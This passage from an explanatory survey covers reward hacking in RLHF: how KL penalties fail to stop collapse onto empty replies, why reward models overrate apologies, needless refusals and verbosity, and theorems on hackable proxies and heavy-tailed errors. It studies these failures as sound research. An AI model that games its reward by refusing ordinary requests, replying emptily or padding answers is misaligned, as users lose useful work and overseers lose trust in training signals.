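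At β = 0.01 the factor becomes (1 − offence)¹⁰⁰, the probability that a hundred readers in a row are not offended. This is about 82% for the refusal, 5% for the bland joke and 0.02% for the good joke. The posterior probability of the refusal is then 64%. At β = 0.0002 the number of unoffended readers rises to 5,000, and the empty response is almost certain. These figures nearly match the table because log(1 − offence) is close to −offence when offence is small.

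This inference is sound. Someone who knew only that 5,000 people had read a reply and none had minded it would be right to suspect that it was blank. Lowering β amounts to adding more evidence, and with this reward all of the evidence is about whether the reply offends.

Korbak and colleagues have no Bayesian explanation for an earlier finding that expected reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training. They say the Bayesian reading so far offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

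### Why silence is cheap

A policy that always gives the same response y has a KL divergence of log(1/π₀(y)) from π₀. For the empty response in the example, this is log 1,000, or about 6.9. The penalty therefore subtracts about 0.07 from the reward at β = 0.01, and about 0.007 at β = 0.001.

Longer responses usually incur a larger KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common implementation, which adds the reward model's score once, at the end of the response, but applies the penalty to every token. The penalty for a token is β times the difference between the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities for it. An empty response is a single end-of-sequence token, so it is penalized once, while a hundred-token answer is penalized a hundred times. If the reference model gives each token of that answer a probability of 0.9, a policy that always writes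 the answer incurs a total penalty of 100 × β × log(1/0.9), or about 10.5β, which is usually more than the penalty for always writing nothing. For a more unusual answer of the same length, with a reference probability of 0.5 per token, the penalty is about 69β.

A policy can give long responses without diverging far from the reference model, because it doesn't have to give the same text every time. If a class of responses has total probability A under the reference model, a policy that gives only those responses, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log(1/A) from the reference model, regardless of their length. Dymetman derives this for the class of correct answers. If half of the reference model's responses are good jokes, restricting the policy to good jokes gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.7. Restricting it to refusals, which make up 4.9% of responses, gives a divergence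 of 3.0.

The KL penalty is large for gibberish, which the reference model almost never produces, and much smaller for refusals, stock phrases and empty responses, which it sometimes produces. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the same weakness in the training of reasoning models. This form of the KL divergence penalizes the policy for producing responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but adds no separate penalty for dropping good responses. A policy can therefore collapse onto a "shortcut" with little penalty if the reference model already uses that shortcut.

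*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a related argument about models that learn without an answer key and are rewarded for answers that agree with the majority of their own attempts. The easiest way to raise this reward is to always give the same final answer. That changes only the few tokens at the end, so the KL penalty is small, while changing the reasoning before them would add to the penalty at every step. This argument is based on the relative size of the penalties, with no measurement of how often this happens. As with the empty response, changing very few tokens is enough to get the whole reward.

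### How well the penalty prevents collapse

A policy can still collapse in practice if the KL penalty is small. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* correctly proves that the optimal policy gives a nonzero probability to every response that has one under the reference model, and concludes that the penalty rules out collapse. But that probability can be tiny: at β = 0.0002, the good joke has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷¹, so no user would ever see it.

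Real policies may also fail to reach the optimum that the formula describes. Dymetman built an example small enough to calculate exactly. The texts are strings of three symbols, each of one of three kinds, and a string is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't check the match directly. As β approaches zero, the ideal optimum spreads its probability over all nine correct strings. The limited policy instead produced one string, the same symbol three times, 97% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.6% at β = 0.01. It could easily produce one correct string but couldn't produce all nine in the right proportions. A large language model is far less limited, so the example shows the mechanism but not how strong it is in practice.

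Khalifa and colleagues observed something similar in GPT-2 with one of their comparison methods, which subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. For the "very positive" classifier, 4,418 of 10,000 samples were the sentence about local journalism and another 3,560 began with one other stock line, so these two groups made up about 80% of the samples. The policy had written repetitive phrases without the penalty. Adding it made the text fluent again, but the samples still lacked variety.

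Other results are more favourable to the penalty. In *ReToolSQL*, a β that started at 0.005 and fell to zero by step 80 slowed the loss of entropy, and accuracy kept improving well past the point where the run without a penalty had stalled. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) used a variant of the penalty with the policy and the reference model swapped. This lowered the reward somewhat but made the model's outputs much less similar to one another. They treated such similarity as a sign of reward hacking.

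Researchers disagree about how large β has to be, or whether it is needed at all. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this. In *ARMOR*, training became unstable after a brief improvement even at β = 0.1. The RLHF Book shows a run of about a million episodes on a checkable reward with β at zero, and describes it as healthy. These β values aren't directly comparable, because the runs differ in model, task and algorithm, and because "collapse" can mean a general breakdown of training as well as convergence on a few outputs. The results do show that no single value of β is safe everywhere.

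### What is the penalty for?

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gave the KL penalty several purposes. It keeps the policy's entropy up and keeps the policy from moving too far from the range of texts where the reward model is valid. In one set of tasks, it was also part of the goal, because people judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Researchers have since disagreed about which purpose is fundamental.

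Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty matters because it preserves the distribution. They point out that maximising reward without a penalty leads to degenerate text, while the method of Khalifa and colleagues, which fits the policy to a target distribution instead of maximising a reward, works well. On this view, training with a KL penalty succeeds because it also fits the policy to a target distribution. The healthy run without a penalty (β = 0) weakens the claim that such training leads to degenerate text, at least for runs of ordinary length. A defender could reply that common algorithms also limit how much the policy changes at each update, which works like a hidden penalty.

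Critics of the Bayesian reading reply that a policy with zero entropy is often desirable, because a model has no reason to sometimes give a worse response when one is best. If users want variety, such as ten different jokes, these critics argue that the reward should give credit for it directly, rather than developers getting it indirectly by keeping the policy close to web text. They value the penalty mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to stay accurate, or for developers to retrain it.

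Others think that staying close to the original text is valuable in itself. Human writing already reflects much of what people know and care about, so it is easier for a reward model to judge small departures from it than to judge arbitrary strings. Some also doubt that anyone will ever be able to reliably reward a goal such as telling the truth. If they're right, the reward will always be partly wrong, and staying close to existing text will remain a useful safeguard. Another argument applies to models meant to predict the world. With the penalty, the trained policy can be understood as the original predictor with some evidence added, which isn't possible without it.

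Much of this disagreement is about how good a reward people will be able to write, which is hard even for a simple joke request. If the reward scores each reply separately, it can't account for whether the user has already heard the joke, so the best policy repeats it. Critics propose scoring each reply in light of the earlier ones, so that a repeated joke would score lower. But if the score still measured only offence, a second empty reply would score as well as the first, because it would be just as inoffensive.

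When the reward is wrong, both camps want the policy to stay near the reference model, though for different reasons. The KL penalty gives only limited protection, because a large enough error in a response's score outweighs the penalty for departing from the reference model. In theory, if a reward model's errors were heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors were not rare enough, there might be no positive β that would prevent this.

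## Why do reward models score some bad outputs highly?

The protection a KL penalty gives a policy depends on the size of the reward model's errors and which outputs they favour. Some errors come from the people who supply the judgements, and others arise when a network turns those judgements into scores. Training the policy then steers it towards the outputs whose scores are raised most by either kind of error.

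### What raters miss

Raters can judge a response only by what they notice in it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A rater who misses a false statement has to choose between two summaries on other grounds, such as fluency or a confident tone, and the reward model then learns to score fluent, confident responses highly.

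Raters also get tired, and those paid a fixed sum per item have a reason to hurry. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, though the rise was steady for only two of them. Agreement among the three also fell fastest in the later batches.

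The resulting judgements are only moderately consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. When their first preference had been slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 cases, not far above chance. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each chatbot response, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models acting as raters also disagreed, giving conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples.

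With enough data, random disagreement does less damage than these figures suggest. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, and carelessness flips a quarter of the labels. The share of labels favouring A drops to 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. A still scores higher, but the best-fitting gap between the scores shrinks from log 9, about 2.2, to log(7/3), about 0.85. Real datasets are finite, so the fitted scores also contain chance errors, which matter more when the gap is smaller. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested the effect of noise with simulated raters and found that, without added noise, win rates kept rising with more samples. The lowest rate of flipped labels at which overoptimisation appeared was 25%. That rate is realistic, since *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) puts the noise in many preference datasets above 20%.

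Errors that many raters share are worse, because more labels only make the reward model fit them more closely. The crowdworkers who rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests made this kind of error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in two datasets was skewed in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

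### Comparisons have no zero point

Even perfect raters would leave some scores undetermined. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the preferences a Bradley–Terry model predicts, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. If one reward model gives two bread recipes 2.0 and 0.5, and another gives them −3.0 and −4.5, both fit the comparison equally well because the scores differ by 1.5 in each case.

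A natural zero for reward scores would be the value of giving no answer, so that a negative score meant "worse than no answer". Comparisons can set this zero only if some of them include an empty response. Suppose the labelers never saw one, and two reward models both happen to give blank text a score of −1. The first model scores two recipes above −1, while the second ranks them in the same order but scores both below −1. The models would be equally accurate on any test that only compares these recipes, but a policy trained on the second would learn to give empty responses.

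Eisenstein and colleagues removed the free constant by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. The penalty pulls the average of the two scores towards zero, so the recipes would get about 0.75 and −0.75. This makes scores from different reward models comparable, as they intended, but it doesn't determine the blank's score, which could still be −2 or 1.

### Text unlike the training data

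A reward model scores any text, including kinds that labelers never compared. Liu and colleagues write the score as a weighted sum of features, which are the numbers the network uses to represent the prompt and response. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 of them. Comparisons determine the weights only to the extent that the compared responses differ in those features.

Suppose a toy reward model scores each response with a weighted sum of two features, its relevance and the number of times it repeats its own first word. If no response in the training data repeats its first word, the second weight has no effect on the loss and stays at its initial value. A response that repeats its first word ten times then gains 4 points if that value was 0.4 and loses 4 if it was −0.4. Real reward models usually adjust their features during training too, but those adjustments also depend on the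 responses in the data.

Training comparisons between ordinary responses can also be too easy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about refusals or format, but not subtle truthfulness.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a response that contained several steps of mathematical reasoning but reached the wrong answer and ignored the required format. It still scored at the 99.8th percentile of all the responses tested. A separate measure of unfamiliarity marked it as unlike the training data. The response was also long, and many reward models give longer responses higher scores, so unfamiliarity may not be the only cause.

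### Features that accompany quality

Any feature that helps a reward model predict which response was preferred will lower its training loss, whether or not that feature made the response better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that came to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy then apologised persistently, and training collapsed. This single case study shows that a reward model can learn such a preference, but not how often this happens.

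Huang and colleagues don't trace the preference to particular comparisons, but safety data could easily produce such a preference. Suppose that in many pairs only one response apologises, that most of these pairs are replies to harmful requests, and that the apologetic response won in 80% of them. A reward model that could detect only the apology would fit these pairs best by adding log 4, or about 1.4, to the score of any response that apologises, even a reply to a request for a bread recipe. A large network could use the prompt to learn that apologies suit only harmful requests, but it would need enough comparisons in which a needless apology lost.

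Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found a similar problem with refusals. Policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded such refusals, while a different harmlessness model penalised them. The problem didn't arise on a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing is correct. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also lists replies that begin with "I'm sorry, I cannot" among its examples of hacking, and labels them overly cautious.

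OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward used to train ChatGPT to have a playful, "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher under this reward than other answers to the same problem. Because the audit compared answers to the same problem, differences in topic can't explain the higher scores. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

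### Same data, different scores

Two reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well and still score other text differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fitted five reward models from each. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different starting models scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Some of those responses were probably of nearly equal quality, but the reward models' rankings of a policy's responses also became less alike as reinforcement learning went on.

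Reward models can score the same response very differently even when they share a starting model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, keeping the underlying language model fixed and varying only the scoring layer. On each of four test sets, the variance of the ten scores for a response averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 2 between two responses means 88% of people should prefer the higher-scoring one. Only part of this variation came from some models scoring every response higher than others by a constant amount.

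When the preference comparisons don't determine a score, the language model that the reward model was built on helps determine it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test in which reward models scored every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. Another from the same developer, trained on the same preference data but built on Meta's Llama, scored versions of "Freedom" highest. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also tend to give slightly higher scores to text written by their own base model.

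### How selection turns small errors into large ones

An output can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The more outputs there are to choose from, the more the reward model tends to overrate the top-scoring one.

Suppose a policy can produce N outputs that are all worthless, and the reward model's error on each is independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The probability that every error is below m standard deviations is Φ(m)ᴺ, where Φ(m) is the probability that a single error is. For 100 outputs this equals one half when m is about 2.5, and for 10,000 when m is about 3.8. The average error of the top-scoring output is close to these values:

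| Worthless outputs | Average error of the top scorer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

A good answer that the reward model correctly scores 3σ above the worthless outputs' true value would beat a randomly chosen worthless output 99.9% of the time, so the reward model would look almost perfect in a test of such pairs. But among 100 worthless outputs, there is a 13% chance that at least one scores higher than the good answer, and among 10,000, about 13 will on average.

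In practice, the quality of outputs varies, so selection also favours those that really are better. Whether it helps on balance depends on where the large errors are. Suppose ordinary answers have true rewards that vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Strange texts all have a true reward of −3, but because they are unfamiliar, their scoring errors have a standard deviation of 2. On average, the top scorers of each kind are:

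| Outputs of each kind | Best ordinary answer: score | True reward | Best strange text: score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | −3 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 4.7 | −3 |

With 100 of each, the highest-scoring output is usually a good, ordinary answer, but with 10,000 of each it is usually a strange text. The top score has risen while the true reward has fallen, which is overoptimisation.

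### Training as a search

Best-of-n sampling does this selection directly by drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning does it gradually, over many rounds of sampling. Huang and colleagues drew 51,200 responses in their dialogue runs, eight per prompt, and about a million in their summarisation runs.

KL divergence from the original policy gives a rough comparison of the two methods. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper limit of log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n sampling, which is about 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.2 for n = 10,000. In the joke example, the policy that always gave an empty response had a divergence of 6.9, between these two limits.

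Their experiments also show the selection effect in real reward models. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, it scored its picks higher than other reward models did. Reward models with a different starting model rated the picks significantly lower, and the gap remained at larger sizes. Those that shared the picker's starting model were more generous, which suggests that they shared some of its errors. (This also limits how much averaging several reward models can help.)

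The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they are therefore correlated across reward models, and they are also correlated across outputs. Two responses that differ by one word usually get nearly the same score, and so nearly the same error. Ten thousand samples may contain far fewer than ten thousand separate chances of a large error, in which case the table overstates the effect.

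A reward model can also make the same error on many prompts, which makes selection more dangerous. In a group of eight equally good responses with independent errors, the top-scoring one has an average error of 1.4σ, and training makes it more probable. If errors are specific to each response, they push the policy in different directions and mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts. A bonus for apologising pushes it the same way each time, so a small error that applies to every prompt can change the policy more than larger random ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), patterns that a preference model favoured spread to most of the policy's responses.

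The policy's samples also depend on earlier scores. Training makes high-scoring kinds of text more common, so the policy produces more variations on them and can reach a large error in the reward model sooner than random sampling would.

### Two accounts of the problem

Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as decision-making under a misspecified model. The reward model is an estimate of the true reward, and training makes a decision based on that estimate. Write the score as the true reward plus an error:

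r̂(x, y) = u(x, y) + e(x, y)

If ŷ is the response with the highest score, the harm from choosing it depends on u(x, ŷ) − max u(x, y), its true reward minus that of the best available response. In the example with 10,000 outputs of each kind, the best ordinary answer has a true reward of about 3.9, so choosing a strange text loses about 6.9 in true reward, even though the typical error on an ordinary answer was only 0.5. Liu and colleagues define the error as u − r̂ and say that large positive errors are harmful, but with that definition the harmful errors are the large negative ones.

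This account explains precisely why held-out accuracy offers so little assurance, because the loss depends on the error at the one output that the optimisation selects. It also connects the problem to established statistics, such as the study of estimates that researchers report because they were large. Theorems about error and regret build on the same quantities. But it doesn't predict which outputs will have large errors. For example, predicting that a reward model will favour apologies requires knowing about the comparisons it was trained on.

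*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "proxy compression hypothesis" to explain where the errors lie. Under this hypothesis, an evaluator compresses the many features that determine how good a response is, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into a simpler score. Responses that differ in important ways can then get the same score, as a valid proof and a fabricated argument might. Wang and colleagues argue that optimisation moves the policy towards whichever of the tied responses is easier to produce. They use the term "survivor features" for traits that still affect the score after compression, such as verbosity and deferential formatting.

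The account also gives a reason to expect outputs that are easy to produce. When a bread recipe and an empty response score equally well for being inoffensive, the empty one is far easier to produce. They can tie without any scoring error, so the explanation also applies to incomplete rewards and to programs that check only final answers.

Reward models score some bad outputs highly because they omit or misweight features that matter. Compression alone can't be the whole explanation, because the true reward in Wang and colleagues' notation is also a single number computed from many features. A score that always ranked responses in the same order as the true reward would be just as compressed, and its highest-scoring response would still be the best one. Developers have to examine the particular reward model and its data to find out which features it omits or misweights.

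Under the hypothesis, policies and evaluators also adapt to each other during training, which can stabilise blind spots instead of removing them. A related loop occurred at OpenAI, where model-written answers went into later training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with the nerdy personality.

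## Is some hacking unavoidable when the reward is imperfect?

Almost every imperfect reward can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. Researchers have proved several versions of this. But their proofs don't show that training will find such a change, and some theorems give conditions under which raising the proxy reward is safe.

### Rewards that can disagree

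Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if moving from one policy to another can raise the expected value of one reward while lowering that of the other. A pair that includes a constant reward is unhackable, because changing the policy cannot raise or lower that reward's expected value. They prove that any other pair is unhackable over the set of all policies only if both rewards rank every policy in the same order. For a language model that gives a single response to a prompt, this means the proxy must equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

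That is a very strict condition, as three replies to the joke request show:

| Reply | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Bland joke | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Good joke | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The proxy's only error is that it undervalues the bland joke, and it still ranks the three replies correctly. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the true order, so by their definition this proxy is not misspecified, yet it is hackable. A policy that tells the good joke half the time and is silent the other half scores 0.45 on both rewards. Switching to this policy from always telling the bland joke raises the proxy reward from 0.2 to 0.45 but lowers the true reward from 0.5 to 0.45.

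This happens because a policy can mix responses in any proportion. Always telling the bland joke earns the same true reward as a mixture of 56% good jokes and 44% empty responses, but the same proxy reward as a mixture with only 22% good jokes. Any mixture between those two figures therefore beats the bland joke on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. Avoiding such a gap requires the two percentages to match for every policy, and then the rewards rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues use a geometric version of this argument for policies that act over many steps, and show that the result still holds when the set of policies contains only near-optimal ones or only nearly deterministic ones.

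The result is different for a finite set of policies. If the only choices were to always give the empty response, always tell the bland joke or always tell the good one, the proxy in the table would be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually changes the reward until two policies tie, just before their ranking would reverse. For example, raising the bland joke's true reward from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a reward that ties the two jokes but reverses no ranking. However, a language model can give its responses any probabilities, so the stricter theorem is the relevant one.

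But a hackable proxy can still be safe to maximise. The proxy in the table is highest when the policy always tells the good joke, and so is the true reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes earlier work as proving that true reward "inevitably declines" under aggressive optimisation of a proxy. The example in the table shows that such a result needs further assumptions about the proxy.

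Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts disagreements that would never matter, such as a policy that earns low proxy reward for washing dishes but happens to solve climate change. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized", but their theorem supports only the claim about hackability.

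### When the reward leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make a stronger prediction from stronger assumptions. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, each with a minimum value, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy depends on only some of these attributes. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it would free resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the proxy could still increase.

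One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
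|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true utility first rises, because revenue and engagement were low, and then falls below where it began.

If a chatbot is rewarded only for being inoffensive, the attribute its reward omits is content, and a response with the minimum content is empty. The theorem applies only if every cut makes the response slightly less offensive. It wouldn't apply to a bread recipe that offends nobody, because cutting the recipe doesn't increase the reward.

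The minimum on content also limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in a second theorem that true utility eventually falls below any chosen level, but only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Content can't fall below zero, so an empty response is useless but no worse. A reward that omits truthfulness or safety could do more harm.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) proves a similar result for legal questions. If a proxy scores only surface features and has no penalty for abstaining, a policy that never commits to an answer is optimal. In its experiment, the share of responses in the required answer format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounted for the whole drop in accuracy. The responses often filled the space available, though, so a policy can also drop the content people want while writing more text.

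Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility can improve if the system holds the omitted attributes constant, or if people keep replacing the proxy with one based on the attributes that currently matter most. The second approach assumes that the system doesn't waste resources and that people can update the proxy faster than the system changes the world. Researchers did something similar in the Pong experiments when they collected new comparisons during training.

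### Low average error

Neither high held-out accuracy nor low average error rules out hacking. Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove that low error on the training distribution doesn't guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is the difference in true reward between the best policy and the one that training produces.

Suppose a reward model's only mistake is to give the empty response 1 instead of 0, and empty responses make up 0.1% of its training distribution. Its average error is 0.001, but if the best response has a true reward of 0.9, the policy that maximises the score has a regret of 0.9. In general, an average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/p on a response with probability p. A low enough average error rules out large mistakes, but for a response that appears once in a billion samples, the average error would have to be below about one billionth, which no human evaluation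 could confirm.

In tasks with many steps, an error in the reward can also do harm because the agent can collect it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should reach a goal but also receives a small reward at a useful stop along the way. Staying at the stop earns one-twentieth of the goal's reward on average. Going to the goal would earn a lower average, because the agent must then spend a long time in a state that gives little reward. The best policy for this reward therefore never leaves the stop. A chatbot that writes one response can't collect an error repeatedly, but an agent working on a long task could.

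### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers use the KL penalty partly to limit the damage from reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

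Their proof constructs a policy that hardly differs from the reference model. Choose a large threshold t, and raise the total probability of responses with errors above t to c/t. These responses add at least c/t × t = c to the average proxy reward, whatever the threshold. With c = 10, the KL divergence depends on how rare such errors were to begin with:

| Threshold t | New probability | KL if errors above t had probability 1/t² | KL if errors above t had probability e⁻ᵗ |
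|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the policy can gain 10 points of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. With the lighter, exponential tail, the divergence stays near 10. The policy in the last row would give about ten strange responses in a million, and the rest would be as good or bad as before. The theorem therefore describes training that fails to improve the policy's responses, while the policy continues to look normal. It doesn't predict that a policy will start giving everyone empty responses.

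Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its score. Because the score is the true reward plus the error, this exponential splits into one factor for each, so independent errors don't interfere with selection for true reward. For example, suppose both are normally distributed under the reference model, and the true reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average true reward under the optimal policy is then 1/β, however widely the errors vary.

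Independence is a demanding assumption, because it requires more than errors that average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. As selection gets stronger, the average true reward approaches 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but either way the true reward stops improving.

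The penalty-only reward doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem. It never exceeds 1, so it can't be heavy-tailed. Its errors also depend strongly on usefulness. If usefulness is the true reward, the error is 1.00 for the empty response, 0.90 for the refusal, 0.47 for the bland joke and 0.02 for the good joke.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the score distributions mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out heavier tails elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between errors and true reward more likely explains the overoptimisation other researchers have measured. They add that the policies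 in their heavy-tail theorem are only one family of high-scoring policies, so training with a KL penalty could well produce a different kind.

### When a correlated proxy is safe

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose proxies that work for ordinary behaviour. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow when people drive normally. But in their simulator, a policy trained to maximise average speed used self-driving cars to block motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved faster while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

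They require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over what the reference model does, and count it as hacking only if the trained policy has a lower true reward than the reference model. They then prove a lower bound. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference model,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²)

Here χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of how far the policy has moved, the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the policy's responses. The proof splits the proxy into a part that varies linearly with the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and changing the policy can shift its average by at most that amount times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from a gain in the true reward.

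The joke example shows what the bound can and can't do. Under the reference probabilities used so far, 1 − offence has a correlation of −0.99 with usefulness, so it doesn't qualify as a proxy at all. Now suppose the reference model is ruder, and a tenth of its replies are insults with a usefulness of 0 and an offence of 0.9. If bland jokes make up 40% of replies and good jokes 45%, with the other two unchanged, the correlation becomes 0.59. The best-scoring reply is still the empty one. The bound treats two possible policies very differently:

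| Policy | Proxy gain | Gain needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Stop insulting people, otherwise unchanged | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Always give the empty response | 0.54 | 25.6 |

Dropping the insults is certain to help, but the proxy gain from silence is far too small to guarantee an improvement. A developer who subtracted the χ² term during training would therefore get a model that drops the insults but does not go silent. The example also suggests an easy check, in which people rate a sample of the reference model's responses and the developer sees whether the ratings correlate with the proxy.

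In a language model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a χ² penalty to 16.94. The KL result varied by 0.27 between runs, so the experiment shows that a penalty helps but not that χ² is better than KL. For each method, the researchers reported the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which a developer usually can't see.

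In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) calculate the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. If G is the proxy gain, their bound is r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²). It is never lower than the earlier bound, but both become positive at the same point, so it doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies. They also point out that the correlation places no limit on the true reward of behaviour the reference model never produces. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, but for a response with a probability of one in a trillion, √χ² is a million, and no realistic proxy gain could offset that.

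### Small changes and sudden shifts

Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that a tiny change in the reward can abruptly change the best policy, even though the highest achievable reward always changes smoothly. For example, if a recipe and an empty response tie for the top score, the slightest bonus for the empty response makes always giving it the only best policy. If m responses tie and the policy spreads its probability evenly over them, a slight bonus for one of them moves (m − 1)/m of that probability to it.

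Xu uses this to explain sudden changes in models' style and behaviour after small changes to their rewards. The mathematics is sound, but it concerns exact optima, which real training may never reach. Xu also shows that an entropy bonus makes the best policy change continuously with the reward. A KL penalty has a similar effect, although the policy still changes rapidly when β is small.

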